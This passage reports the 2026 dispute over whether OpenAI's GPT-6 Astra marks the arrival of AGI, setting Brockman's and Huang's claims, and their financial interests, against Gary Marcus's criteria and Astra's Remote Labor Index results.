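The dispute grew after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Live Science, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted that people would look back on this period as when AGI was created, perhaps with this model. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that Brockman shared Huang's statement and wrote that "We're now moving into the AGI era", whichever model one chose as its start. Both men have a financial interest in the claim, because OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia sells chips to AI companies.

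Gary Marcus objected that Huang had given no evidence or definition. Marcus published ten criteria of his own and judged that Astra met only one or two. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he considers Astra's advances in areas such as programming important but sees no evidence of the general abilities that AGI requires. He and Brockman therefore disagree partly about how much success in a few fields should count.

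Business Standard points out that OpenAI's own definition of artificial general intelligence has two parts, breadth and autonomy, and that Astra comes closer to meeting the autonomy part than any earlier OpenAI model. Breadth is harder to defend, because Astra produced acceptable work for about one project in five on the Remote Labor Index and so did not outperform people at most of that work.
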